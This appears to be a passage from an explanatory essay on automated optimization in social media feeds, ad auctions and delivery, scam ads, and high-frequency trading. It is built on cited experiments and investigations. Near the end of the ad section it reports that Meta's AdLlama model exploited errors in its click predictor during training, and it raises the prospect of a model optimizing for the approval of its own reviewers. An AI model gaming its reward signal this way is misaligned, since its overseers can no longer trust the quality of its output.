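During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with time-ordered ones. People used the platforms less and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or on polarization. Related experiments with Meta found no effect on polarization from removing reshared posts or from showing fewer posts by like-minded sources. The reshare result is a reason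 not to expect too much from the limits that Facebook's data scientists proposed, although those scientists were mainly concerned with falsehood and violent content rather than polarization.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, suggest one reason for these null results: switching an algorithm off may not undo its earlier effects. They paid 4,965 American users of X to stay on a randomly assigned feed, either ranked or time-ordered, for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About three quarters had been using the ranked feed, the default, and the rest had chosen the time-ordered one, so the study could test the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

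Switching people from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one raised their engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, about 25% of those who switched called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the time-ordered feed. Switching people from the ranked feed to the time-ordered one had no significant effect on any of these opinions, even though this half of the experiment had about three times as many participants. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty, their hostility to the other party or their well-being.

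Compared with the time-ordered feed, the ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists. Conservative posts were about 20% more common, and liberal posts about 3% more common. People who switched to the ranked feed began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would then appear in either feed. This may explain why turning the algorithm off changed little, but people who had deliberately chosen the time-ordered feed may also respond differently from those who had kept the default.

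The experiment also cannot show how much of the conservative tilt comes from maximizing engagement, because it tested the algorithm as a whole, including other choices built into it. Gauthier and colleagues say that their results depend partly on the preferences of the platform's owner, and Elon Musk had bought the company the year before the experiment. But an earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favored right-wing content under its previous owners.

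### Changing the ranking instead of removing it

Other researchers have kept the ranked feed and altered only part of it. For *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and had them install a browser extension. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four. The extension changed nothing for three days. For the next week, it moved flagged posts far down the feed for one group and added more of them for another. Each group had its own control group. The researchers deleted no posts because doing so might raise concerns about censorship, Chenyan Jia told Northeastern Global News in *New research reveals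 algorithms’ hidden political power*.

Participants rated their feelings toward the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended about 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended about 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with roughly three years of the long-term US trend in these feelings. The estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the group that saw fewer hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true effect could be almost nothing or nearly twice the estimate. People also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling the calmer feed, but a survey after the experiment found no lasting difference in emotions.

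In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment for six months rather than a week, around the 2024 election, with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. They tested five alternative rankings against the platforms' own. One raised posts that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity, and another did the same while lowering insults and moral outrage. The other three added news from reliable sources, posts that defied party stereotypes, or posts that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value.

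Averaged over the five, the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. The change was small and only just statistically significant, and the gap was one of ten outcomes tested. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. They could change feeds only on desktop computers, so participants still saw the usual feeds on their phones, which probably made the effects smaller.

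People given the alternative feeds reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (0.038 SD), mainly in the groups that got added news or posts defying stereotypes. Both of those rankings put posts from strangers into the feed, and the second replaced political posts that users might have valued. The ranking that raised constructive posts and lowered outrage narrowed the political gap without significantly worsening reported experience, which makes it the most promising of the five.

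### What a calmer feed costs the platform

Less hostile feeds would be easier to get if platforms lost nothing by providing them. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, using an extension that hid rude or hostile text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. One of the researchers gives the number of users as 742 in ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025). Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that the software classified 6.6% of the content shown to these users as toxic.

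People whose browser extension hid toxic posts spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer advertisements. They also wrote less toxic posts, so some of the toxicity seems contagious. In a separate survey experiment, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found evidence that toxic posts arouse curiosity and that engaging content does not necessarily make people better off. They conclude that platforms face a trade-off between reducing toxicity and increasing engagement.

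The reranking experiments found less of a trade-off. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts when they moved hostile posts down in the feed. The differences pointed toward lower engagement, though, and a study this size could miss a loss that would matter to a company with a very large audience. In the six-month experiment, people spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but about 19 more on X.

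The increase at X is surprising if its ranking was already maximizing time spent. Stray and colleagues infer that platforms can sometimes benefit society without hurting their business. X may have been using a poor optimizer, or optimizing for something else. The results may also differ because hiding a post removes something people would have read, while reranking replaces it with another post.

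### A sleep campaign that kept people awake

A platform can also show restraint by adding content meant to reduce use. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms asked 28 celebrities to record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time to go to bed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 users in the campaign with 100,000 in a control group in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

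Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a fixed bonus to the scores of these videos for users in the campaign. The bonus ended once a person saw one of them, so it directly changed at most one recommendation per person, while the average user sees about 400 videos a day. In the treatment group, 18% saw a reminder, compared with 2% in the control group.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later, while total use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks and then returned to normal.

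Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to detect that they liked them. The reminders made it show them more, and their reactions became new training data. After the bonus ended, the feed continued to show more games, anime and sports, which celebrity fans also tended to watch, and less news and fewer videos about books. Nobody had to intend the health campaign to increase use, because the recommender was still learning to predict engagement and the campaign gave it useful data.

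Another possible explanation is that the celebrities worked as advertisements for the platform, making people want to watch more of everything. Luo and colleagues consider this less likely because viewing of live streams, which this recommender does not control, did not change, and because the categories that gained recommendations were those most closely connected with celebrity videos. But they cannot rule it out. They also argue that the recommender learned most about people to whom it had previously shown a moderate amount of celebrity content, but the differences between those people and others were within the margin of error. The size of the effect is another reason for caution, because it implies that seeing one reminder, a clip of less than 30 seconds, nearly doubled late-night use among the people who saw it because of the campaign. The groups were random and large, so the increase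 is well established, but the explanation is less certain.

The episode shows a weakness in design judgment. People at the platform chose a restrained action but left in place a system that learned from the results to increase engagement. An ordinary test would have counted the campaign as a success because total engagement is the platform's main business metric. To notice the failure, someone had to check late-night use separately and treat an increase as bad.

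### Netflix and the difference a subscription makes

Recommendations can also help people find things they enjoy. Netflix's recommender accounts for about 80% of viewing on the service, and the company periodically tests its improvements to the recommender by withholding them from a small share of subscribers. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) analyzes one such test, which involved 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start of the test, while the other received each improvement as it came out.

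Improving the recommender increased viewing and shifted it from the biggest hits toward moderately popular titles. Aridor and colleagues explain that a recommender with little information about a title's audience tends to recommend hits instead. A better one needs less data to predict who would like a less famous film. It gains little with the most obscure titles, because too few people watch them to provide enough data.

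In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026) estimated how much engagement Netflix would lose with simpler recommendation methods. They fitted a statistical model to the choices of two million users and checked it against a randomized experiment. Going back to the kind of algorithm Netflix used about ten years earlier would reduce engagement by 4%, recommending the same popular titles to everyone by 12%, and recommending at random by 16%. These figures are estimates from the model, since Netflix did not give subscribers the worse recommendations.

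Nearly all of the researchers in both studies worked for Netflix. None of these results directly measures whether people were better off. Aridor and colleagues reason that people play a newly recommended title only if they prefer it to doing something else. That is plausible for someone choosing a film, but the Twitter audit shows that what people do can differ from what they say they want. Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about the value to users.

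A subscription changes what the company gains from an extra hour of use. An ad-funded platform can show more ads in that hour, so it earns more even if the user regrets the time. A subscriber pays the same fee however much they watch, so the extra hour benefits the company only if it makes them more likely to stay. Netflix still tracks engagement because it correlates strongly with long-term satisfaction and retention, but a subscription gives it less reason to want viewing that people later regret, especially if the regret leads them to cancel. None of these experiments compares the same feed under the two business models, so the size of this difference is unknown.

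Social media companies have reasons not to switch to charging users. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,810 Facebook users and argue in *Social media advertising loads as prices* (2026) that people are more sensitive to paying money than to seeing more ads. If so, a feed that began to charge could lose many users to free rivals, even if they would prefer what it showed them.

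### How far engagement departs from users' interests

For most of what people see, the gap between engagement and their interests looks small. Twitter users slightly preferred the ranked posts overall, and Netflix's improvements led people to watch a wider range of titles. The gap is clearer for political posts, where the ranking favored anger and people liked the results less than a list of recent posts. The late-night videos may also show a gap, though Luo and colleagues measured use, not sleep or regret.

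The experiments disagree most about whether feeds make people more hostile to the other party.

| Experiment | Change to the feed | Duration | Feelings toward the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Time order replaced ranking on Facebook and Instagram | Up to three months | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking turned on or off at X | Seven weeks | No detectable change |
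| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down at X | One week | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on three platforms | Six months | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees narrower |

These results may be compatible. A time-ordered feed still contains every hostile post from the accounts a person follows, whereas Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to such posts by 91%. The content of the feed may therefore matter more than whether an algorithm ranks it. Even so, the effects are one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims that algorithms divide society.

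The experiments provide little evidence about the harms at issue in the 2026 trials. Gauthier et al. and Stray et al. found no effect on well-being, but they studied adults and reported averages, which can hide serious harm to a small number of heavy users. The experiments also changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so a politician who had learned to write angry posts had no reason to stop. They therefore could not measure how ranking changes what people post, which is what BuzzFeed and the Polish party complained about. Stray et al. expect that changing the ranking for everyone would reduce polarization more, partly because it would give people a reason to write different posts.

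## Automated ad bidding and ad delivery

Software also chooses the ads that Meta places between posts. When a newspaper sold advertising space, a salesperson agreed a price with the advertiser, and every reader of the page saw the same ad. A social media site or search engine sells each ad view separately, which makes far too many sales for salespeople to consider one by one.

### From page load to ad

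To advertise on Facebook, a business supplies text and images, describes the audience it wants and chooses an objective, such as views, clicks or sales. It also sets a budget, and Facebook can bid on its behalf. *Discrimination through optimization* (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) calls this phase ad creation and distinguishes it from ad delivery, in which the platform decides who within the audience sees the ad.

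Delivery begins when someone scrolls toward a place where an ad can appear. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the steps from inside Meta. The system gathers the ads whose audience includes this person, narrows them down in several ranking stages and enters the rest in an auction. The winning ad goes to the person's screen. The winner is the ad with the highest total value, which Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give as:

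total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will do what the advertiser wants. Suppose a gym bids $2 for a click and a shoe shop bids $1. If the software predicts a 1% chance of a click on the gym's ad and a 3% chance for the shop's, the gym's bid works out to 2 cents each time the ad is shown and the shop's to 3 cents. If their quality scores are equal, the shop wins even though it bid half as much. Meta's software sets the estimated action rate, the quality score and usually the bid, and the advertiser sees none of them.

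### One multiplier for every bid

Advertisers used to set bids themselves, for example one for each group of search terms. With automated bidding they state a goal and some limits, and software works out a bid for each auction. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, all at Google, survey the theory. In the simplest version, the bidder wants as much value as possible from a fixed budget B. If ad j has value vⱼ and price pⱼ, the task is to win a set of ads that

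maximizes Σvⱼ, subject to Σpⱼ ≤ B.

Value here usually means predicted clicks or sales. Some advertisers set a required return, either instead of a budget or alongside one, so that total value must be at least some multiple of total spending. The software has only an estimate of the value when it bids, and the true figure may arrive long after the auction. *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) includes this difficulty in its formulation of the problem.

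The software also has to bid before it knows the price. This is much less of a problem in a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The winner's own bid doesn't set the price, so a bid of 5 is in effect an offer to buy at any price below 5. To get the most from its budget, the software needs to buy the ads with the most value per dollar, which it can do by dividing every ad's value by the same number and bidding the result. In this example the budget is 7 and the divisor is 1.9.

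| Ad | Value | Price | Value ÷ price | Bid (value ÷ 1.9) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 5.26 | Wins |
| Second | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 4.21 | Loses |
| Third | 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.16 | Wins |

The bidder spends exactly 7 and gets a value of 16. The only other purchases it could afford are single ads, worth 10 at most. Any divisor between 1.6 and 2 would have given the same result.

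The method works in general. Call the divisor μ. A bid of v/μ wins whenever v − μp is positive and loses whenever it is negative, so the ads it wins have the highest possible total of v − μp. Suppose these ads use up the budget exactly. Any other affordable set with more value would then have a higher total of v − μp, but no set does. In practice the ads rarely use up the budget exactly, but over thousands of small auctions the remainder hardly matters.

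Whether a single multiplier is optimal depends on the auction. In 2019, Google's ad exchange moved to first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. A single multiplier is generally not optimal in these auctions. Researchers still use single multipliers as a standard model of automated bidders, as in *Complexity of Autobidding Equilibria in GSP Sponsored Shopping* (2026).

Saving money does not improve this type of bidder's result, because spending is only a limit. Suppose the three ads above are worth $10, $8 and $6, and the advertiser sets no budget but requires at least $1 of value for each $1 spent. The bidder can buy all three for $12 and get $24 of value. It can then pay $5 for a fourth ad worth $2, because the total, $26 of value for $17, still meets the requirement. A person approving each purchase would probably refuse the fourth ad. The advertiser can avoid such purchases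 by having the bidder maximize value minus cost, but many advertisers find it hard to put a dollar value on a click.

### Pacing and fully automated markets

Nobody knows in advance which divisor will spend the budget evenly, so the software adjusts it as it goes. Advertisers call this pacing. One method that Aggarwal and colleagues describe, for a bidder that maximizes value minus cost, divides each value by 1 + α and changes α after every auction:

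new α = α + η × (price just paid − average budget per auction)

The price counts as zero after a loss, α never falls below zero, and η is a small step size. With $100 for 1,000 auctions, the average budget is 10 cents per auction. If η is 0.03, winning an ad for 60 cents raises α by 0.015 and makes later bids slightly lower. A loss reduces α by 0.003, so five losses cancel one such win. If the auctions remain statistically similar, this rule does almost as well as bidding with perfect foresight. The total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of auctions, so the shortfall per auction shrinks toward zero.

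The theory is less reassuring when all the bidders are automated. Economists measure the efficiency of such a market by the most that advertisers could pay in total for the ads they win, given their budgets and required returns. In second-price auctions where each bidder uses one multiplier, a stable outcome always reaches at least half of the best possible total, but in some cases the total is arbitrarily close to half.

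A hypothetical example shows how so much value can be lost. One ad slot is worth $10 to shop A and nothing to shop B. Another is worth $1 to A and $10 to B. Each shop requires at least $1 of value per $1 spent. A wins the first slot for nothing, which leaves it free to overpay for the second. It multiplies its values by 11, so it bids $11 for the second slot and beats B's bid of $10. A pays B's bid of $10 and receives $11 of value across the two slots, which meets its requirement. B can't outbid A because it would have to pay $11 for a slot worth $10. Both bidders follow their instructions correctly, but the slots produce only $11 of value, when giving the second one to B would have produced $20.

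A guarantee of half the possible value is a worst case, and real markets may do much better. The bids may also never settle, since the multipliers of three automated bidders can cycle forever. Other work in the survey shows that some pacing methods still preserve half the possible value even then.

These results measure only what advertisers gain. According to the survey, a standard truthful auction can be arbitrarily inefficient when ads harm the people who see them, though suitable minimum prices restore a guarantee on efficiency. The software will maximize clicks even when this harms users, unless someone puts a price on the harm or forbids it.

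### Delivery that skewed by sex and race

In 2019 Ali and colleagues tested whether ad delivery could treat groups of people differently without the advertiser asking for it. They spent over $8,500 on hundreds of Facebook ads and compared the people who saw them. When they ran identical ads with different budgets, the audience was more than 55% men for the smallest budgets and less than 45% men for the largest. This is probably because other advertisers bid more to reach women, so a small budget reaches mostly men.

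The content of the ad mattered more. With the same budget and target audience, an ad for bodybuilding went mostly to men and one for cosmetics almost entirely to women. The images caused most of the difference. To find out whether the software was reacting to users' clicks or to the images themselves, Ali and colleagues made the images 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image data remained in the file. When the ads targeted all US users, the audience was still about 60% men for the "male" images and about 45% for the "female" ones. Facebook was evidently classifying the images automatically and predicting who would respond before any users had done so.

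The researchers then advertised real vacancies in eleven occupations, with the same target audience and budget for each. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience reached was 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Since the ads ran at the same time, differences in competition from other advertisers cannot explain the gaps. Housing ads showed little skew by sex, but the Black share of their audiences ranged from 51% to over 72%.

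These figures describe a small set of ads written by researchers, so they do not show how job or housing ads perform in general. Facebook does not report race, so the researchers inferred it from location, using North Carolina voter records to choose audiences of one race in each area. About a tenth of the views fell outside those areas, but such errors are far too small to explain the largest gaps.

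The ads were set to maximize clicks, and the software may have predicted clicks correctly. But a woman might want to hear about a lumber job even if most women do not, and a count of clicks doesn't capture that. An employment agent who told only men about the job would have known what he was doing, and US law would have held him responsible. On Facebook, the advertiser had asked to reach everyone, and no employee had decided to favor men.

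### The housing settlement

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta for discrimination in housing ads and announced a settlement the same day. The fine was $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Meta also had to stop using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing audience, and had to build a correction for its ad delivery system.

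The correction compares the people who have seen a housing ad with the people who could have. For each group, Meta calculates its share of the ad's views and its share of all ad views among the eligible audience over the past 30 days. It then adds the absolute differences between the two shares and halves the total. If men received 40% of an ad's views and women 60%, but each group received 50% of the eligible audience's views, the result is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This means 10% of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to match the eligible audience's split. Meta calls this number the variance, though it is different from statistical variance.

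When the number is too high, software changes the ad's bids using two models, one for sex and one for race, which Meta estimates from surname and zip code. According to Timmaraju and colleagues, each model receives a summary of a person's behavior and a deliberately imprecise count of which groups the ad has reached too seldom, but never the person's sex or race. The models are trained on simulated auctions to predict which people are likely to even out the count. The software raises the bid only if both models output an increase. This works because behavior reveals a good deal about sex and race, which is presumably also why the original delivery skewed.

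In a two-week test on live ads, the version that could raise and lower bids cut the share of housing ads with a variance above 10% by about three quarters for sex and about half for race. The Justice Department required Meta to keep the variance for sex at or below 10% on 91.7% of the larger housing ads, and the variance for race at or below 10% on 81.0% of them. An outside reviewer would check the figures, and a court would oversee compliance through June 27, 2026.

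Imana and colleagues tested the correction independently by buying pairs of identical ads and labeling one of each pair as housing, which switches the correction on. In all 18 tests for race, the variance was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it. They had to estimate the eligible shares from the corrected ads themselves, which may make the correction look somewhat better than it is, but the correction did change who saw the ads. There was less to correct for sex, where the variance was already under 5% in 15 of 18 tests.

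With the correction, the ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each thousand people rose by 12%. In four of six tests with an ad for a hair product, both of the groups compared saw less of the ad. Imana and colleagues found that splitting the budget between groups would achieve fairness while reaching more people at a lower cost.

Imana and colleagues also found ways to meet the targets without much benefit to anyone. An ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would have a variance of zero, because the formula counts views instead of people. The targets also count every ad equally, however many people see it. Using political ads as a stand-in, they calculated that exempting the largest 19% of ads would exempt about 79% of all views. They do not accuse Meta of doing so, but because the variance is a proxy for fair access, an optimizer could exploit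 these gaps if its owner allowed it.

Meta had said it would voluntarily extend the correction to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. Imana and colleagues ran the hair-product ad under each label. Without the correction, Black users made up 60–65% of its audience. With the housing label, the share was 43–44%, close to the estimated target, but with the job and credit labels it was still 55–60%. This was one ad tested on three audiences, so it cannot show how the correction works everywhere. Still, Meta had the same software available for all three labels, and the clear difference appeared with the housing label, where a court could enforce a numerical target.

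### Scam ads and the cost of removing them

A platform also has to decide whose ads to accept. In November 2025 Reuters published an investigation by Jeff Horwitz based on internal Meta documents, which is reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In late 2024 Meta projected that 10.1% of that year's revenue, about $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. It estimated that its users saw 15 billion ads a day with clear signs of fraud, and that these ads brought in about $7 billion a year.

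Meta's software estimates the probability that an advertiser is a fraudster. According to the documents, the company banned an advertiser only if that probability was at least 95%. If banning and doing nothing were the only choices, and a wrongful ban were as bad as a missed fraudster, the right threshold would be 50%. A 95% threshold would be right only if a wrongful ban were 19 times as bad as a missed fraudster (0.95 ÷ 0.05).

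Meta also had a policy it called "penalty bids", which made suspected fraudsters below the threshold pay more to win an auction. This resembles the remedy in auction theory, where a minimum price can make advertisers pay for the harm they do to users. But the extra money went to Meta, not the victims, and a profitable fraudster could still afford the higher price. The delivery system also kept predicting who would respond, so people who clicked on one scam ad were likely to see more.

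Managers again protected the main metric, revenue, by limiting how much of it enforcement could cost. Under a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million in the first half of that year. The limit included revenue lost by mistakenly blocking honest ads. The manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails."

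The company planned to reduce the share of revenue from scams and banned goods from 10.1% in 2024 to 7.3% by the end of 2025 and 5.8% in 2027. That is a much larger change than 0.15%, but the two figures may be consistent, because when a scam ad disappears, the next-highest bidder takes its place and the company loses only the difference in price.

Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted view. He called the 10.1% estimate "rough and overly-inclusive", saying it counted many legitimate ads, but declined to give a corrected figure. He said the 0.15% came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said penalty bids were meant to reduce scams by making suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that tests showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue. He added that user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months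 and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads in 2025.

If the tests went as Stone says, Meta's managers showed some restraint by accepting a small loss of revenue for fewer scams. The documents suggest that how much restraint they showed depended on legal risk. One from November 2024 noted that the scam ads with the highest legal risk brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any settlement with regulators would cost. It also stated that leaders had decided to act only in response to impending regulation. Stone denied that this was company policy.

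### Did the machine or the managers set the limit?

A second Reuters investigation, published in December 2025, provides the clearest evidence, which concerns Meta's Chinese advertisers. Meta calculated that about 19% of its revenue from China came from scams and other banned ads. A special team cut the share to 9% in the second half of 2024. According to a document, Meta asked the team to pause its work after a follow-up from Zuckerberg, and later disbanded the team. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary, and that Zuckerberg had not ordered its closure and had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide.

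The fraudulent ads ran through automated auctions throughout, whoever made the decision. Managers decided how high the software's estimate of the probability of fraud had to be to justify action. The ads' share fell by half when people tried harder to remove them and rose again after that effort stopped. Fraudsters may also have changed their methods, but the sequence suggests that managers had a good deal of control over the amount of harm.

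Automation still made their leniency far more harmful. A clerk who took orders for ads might have refused an obvious swindle, although newspapers accepted plenty of dubious ads. Meta showed scam ads 15 billion times a day, mostly without any such check by a person, and its system helped swindlers find the people most likely to respond. Some of the leniency was also commercial favoritism. A small advertiser could be flagged for financial fraud at least eight times before Meta blocked it, while some large accounts remained active after more than 500 strikes.

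An internal review in April 2025 concluded that it was easier to advertise scams on Meta's platforms than on Google, and according to other documents, some of Meta's main competitors were better at removing fraud. If rivals managed to be stricter, competition with them can hardly have forced Meta to be lenient. Competition in AI may have contributed, however, because Meta wanted revenue to pay for its race to build it.

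### Ad text trained on clicks

Software has also begun to write the ads. Meta offers advertisers a tool that uses a language model to suggest variations on their text. At first the model imitated good examples. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a new version, AdLlama, trained to write text that people would click on.

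They trained a second model on about 7 million pairs of old ads that differed only in their text, to predict which ad in each pair had the higher click rate. It was right about 57% of the time on pairs it had not seen, not far above chance. They then had the language model write ads, scored each one with this predictor and adjusted the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. The score included a penalty for length, because the language model tended to write too much.

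The trial ran for ten weeks in early 2024, with 34,849 US advertisers and about 640,000 ad variations. Half of the advertisers got AdLlama and half got a model trained only to imitate. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from roughly 3.1% to 3.3%. Given the standard error, the gain could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 13%, so it is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers given AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations, which suggests they liked its proposals.

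Clicks are a proxy even for the advertiser, who usually wants sales. Jiang and colleagues, who all worked at Meta, used clicks because purchases are too rare to give a reliable signal. The trial did not measure whether people bought more, whether the ads were accurate or whether anyone regretted clicking.

The proxy began to fail during training, an example of Goodhart's law. The predicted score kept rising, but after a certain point the text became repetitive or irrelevant because the model had started to exploit errors in the predictor. The researchers chose an earlier version of the model instead, using a second predictor and a small number of human ratings. They caught the problem through design judgment because nonsense is easy to recognize. A fluent but misleading ad would have been harder to catch this way.

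Together, these systems can already handle most of an ad campaign, including finding the audience, setting each bid, drafting the text and showing the best-performing version more often. The advertiser still provides the product, the goal and the budget, and in the AdLlama trial also had to choose each text before anyone saw it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that future versions could take into account how likely advertisers are to choose a text. The model would then learn to write ads that advertisers approve as well as ads that users click, so it would be optimizing for the approval of the person who was supposed to check its text.

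## High-frequency trading and the race for speed

A stock exchange usually processes each order as it arrives, so a firm can profit by getting there a few millionths of a second before its rivals. High-frequency trading firms compete on this speed, using software that decides when to buy, sell or cancel faster than any person could review its decisions. A bidder in an ad auction gains nothing by being first, because the auction collects all the bids for an ad view before comparing them.

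People on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades in the 1990s and early 2000s, so algorithmic trading, unlike Facebook's feed, can be compared with the same business run by people. At least one exchange has also changed its rules while keeping the machines, which helps separate the effect of the software from the effect of the rules.

### One race, step by step

For each stock, an exchange keeps an order book, a list of offers to buy and sell that nobody has yet accepted. Suppose the highest offer to buy a share is $9.99 and the lowest offer to sell is $10.01. The 2-cent gap is the spread. An investor who wants to buy at once pays $10.01, and one who wants to sell at once gets $9.99. If several offers have the same price, the exchange fills the oldest first.

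Many of these offers come from market makers, firms that stand ready to both buy and sell. A market maker that buys from one investor at $9.99 and sells to another at $10.01 earns the spread, and the two investors don't have to wait for each other. The market maker can lose money if the value of the share changes while its offers are still in the book.

Now suppose a stock index jumps on the futures exchange in Chicago, and the share is now worth $10.05. Every fast firm sees the jump at almost the same moment. The market maker's software sends a message canceling its offer to sell at $10.01, while its rivals' software sends orders to buy at that price. The exchange's computer processes the messages one at a time. Unless the cancellation comes first, a rival buys for $10.01 a share worth $10.05, and the market maker loses the 4 cents. The exchange then tells the market maker that its cancellation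 came too late.

Latency arbitrage, which traders also call sniping, means trading against a price that is a moment out of date. Traders race to act on the same information, and the fastest wins. The same share may trade in many places (the United States has 16 stock exchanges and more than 50 other venues), so a large enough price change in one place starts races in the others.

### Why faster machines do not shrink the prize

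Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, model this contest. If all news is public, the following condition fixes the spread:

λᵢ × s/2 = λₚ × L

Here s is the spread, λᵢ is the rate at which investors trade, λₚ is the rate at which public news moves the price, and L is the average loss on an offer that a rival snipes. The left side is what investors pay to trade, since each trade costs them half the spread. The right side is the total prize in the races.

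In the example, half the spread is 1 cent and the jump is 5 cents, so L is 4 cents. Suppose one such jump happens each minute and investors make four one-share trades a minute. Both sides of the condition then equal 4 cents a minute. If five equally fast firms take part, one as the market maker and four as snipers, each has a one-in-five chance of being first.

| Cents per minute | From investors | From races | Total |
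|---|---|---|---|
| Market maker | +4.0 | −3.2 | 0.8 |
| Each of the four snipers | 0 | +0.8 | 0.8 |

Market makers and snipers earn the same, so no firm wants to switch roles. If the spread were wider, snipers would earn more as market makers and would undercut the existing one, and if it were narrower, the market maker would earn more as a sniper. In real markets some traders also have private information, so the full condition includes the market maker's losses to those traders as an added term on the right side.

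The condition does not depend on the speed of the machines. If all five firms become a thousand times faster, the news still arrives once a minute and still moves the price by 5 cents. Budish and colleagues found the same pattern in trading data, where competition had raised the speed needed to take the opportunities but had not made them smaller or rarer. They valued one of these trades, between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the same index, at about $75 million a year. Ye, Yao and Gai (2013) likewise found that spreads on Nasdaq did not change when the exchange's delays fell from millionths to billionths of a second.

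Each firm still has to invest. Suppose new equipment costs 0.5 cents a minute. If the other firms upgrade, a firm that refuses will lose every race and its income will fall from 0.8 cents to nothing, but if it upgrades too, it will keep 0.3 cents. If no other firm upgrades, it can win every race by upgrading. Each firm is better off upgrading in both cases, so the five firms together spend 2.5 cents a minute to divide the same 4 cents. In 2010, Spread Networks spent $300 million on a straight cable between New York and Chicago that saved 3 milliseconds. Traders have since turned to microwave links, and some put equipment on the roofs of exchanges.

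Restraint by one firm would achieve very little here. If one sniper stopped on principle, the other four firms would split the 4 cents at 1 cent each, and investors would pay the same spread.

### What the exchange's messages revealed

Ordinary market data leave out the losers of a race, because an order that fails never changes the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this with the complete message traffic of the London Stock Exchange, which Britain's financial regulator had obtained by legal request. The data included about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015 and covered the 350 largest listed companies.

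They counted an event as a race when at least two traders tried to take or cancel offers at the same price, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. This window averaged about 200 microseconds.

A share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had an average of 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Messages arriving at random would have produced fewer than four a day. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. The races in one share took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of trading by value. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's system.

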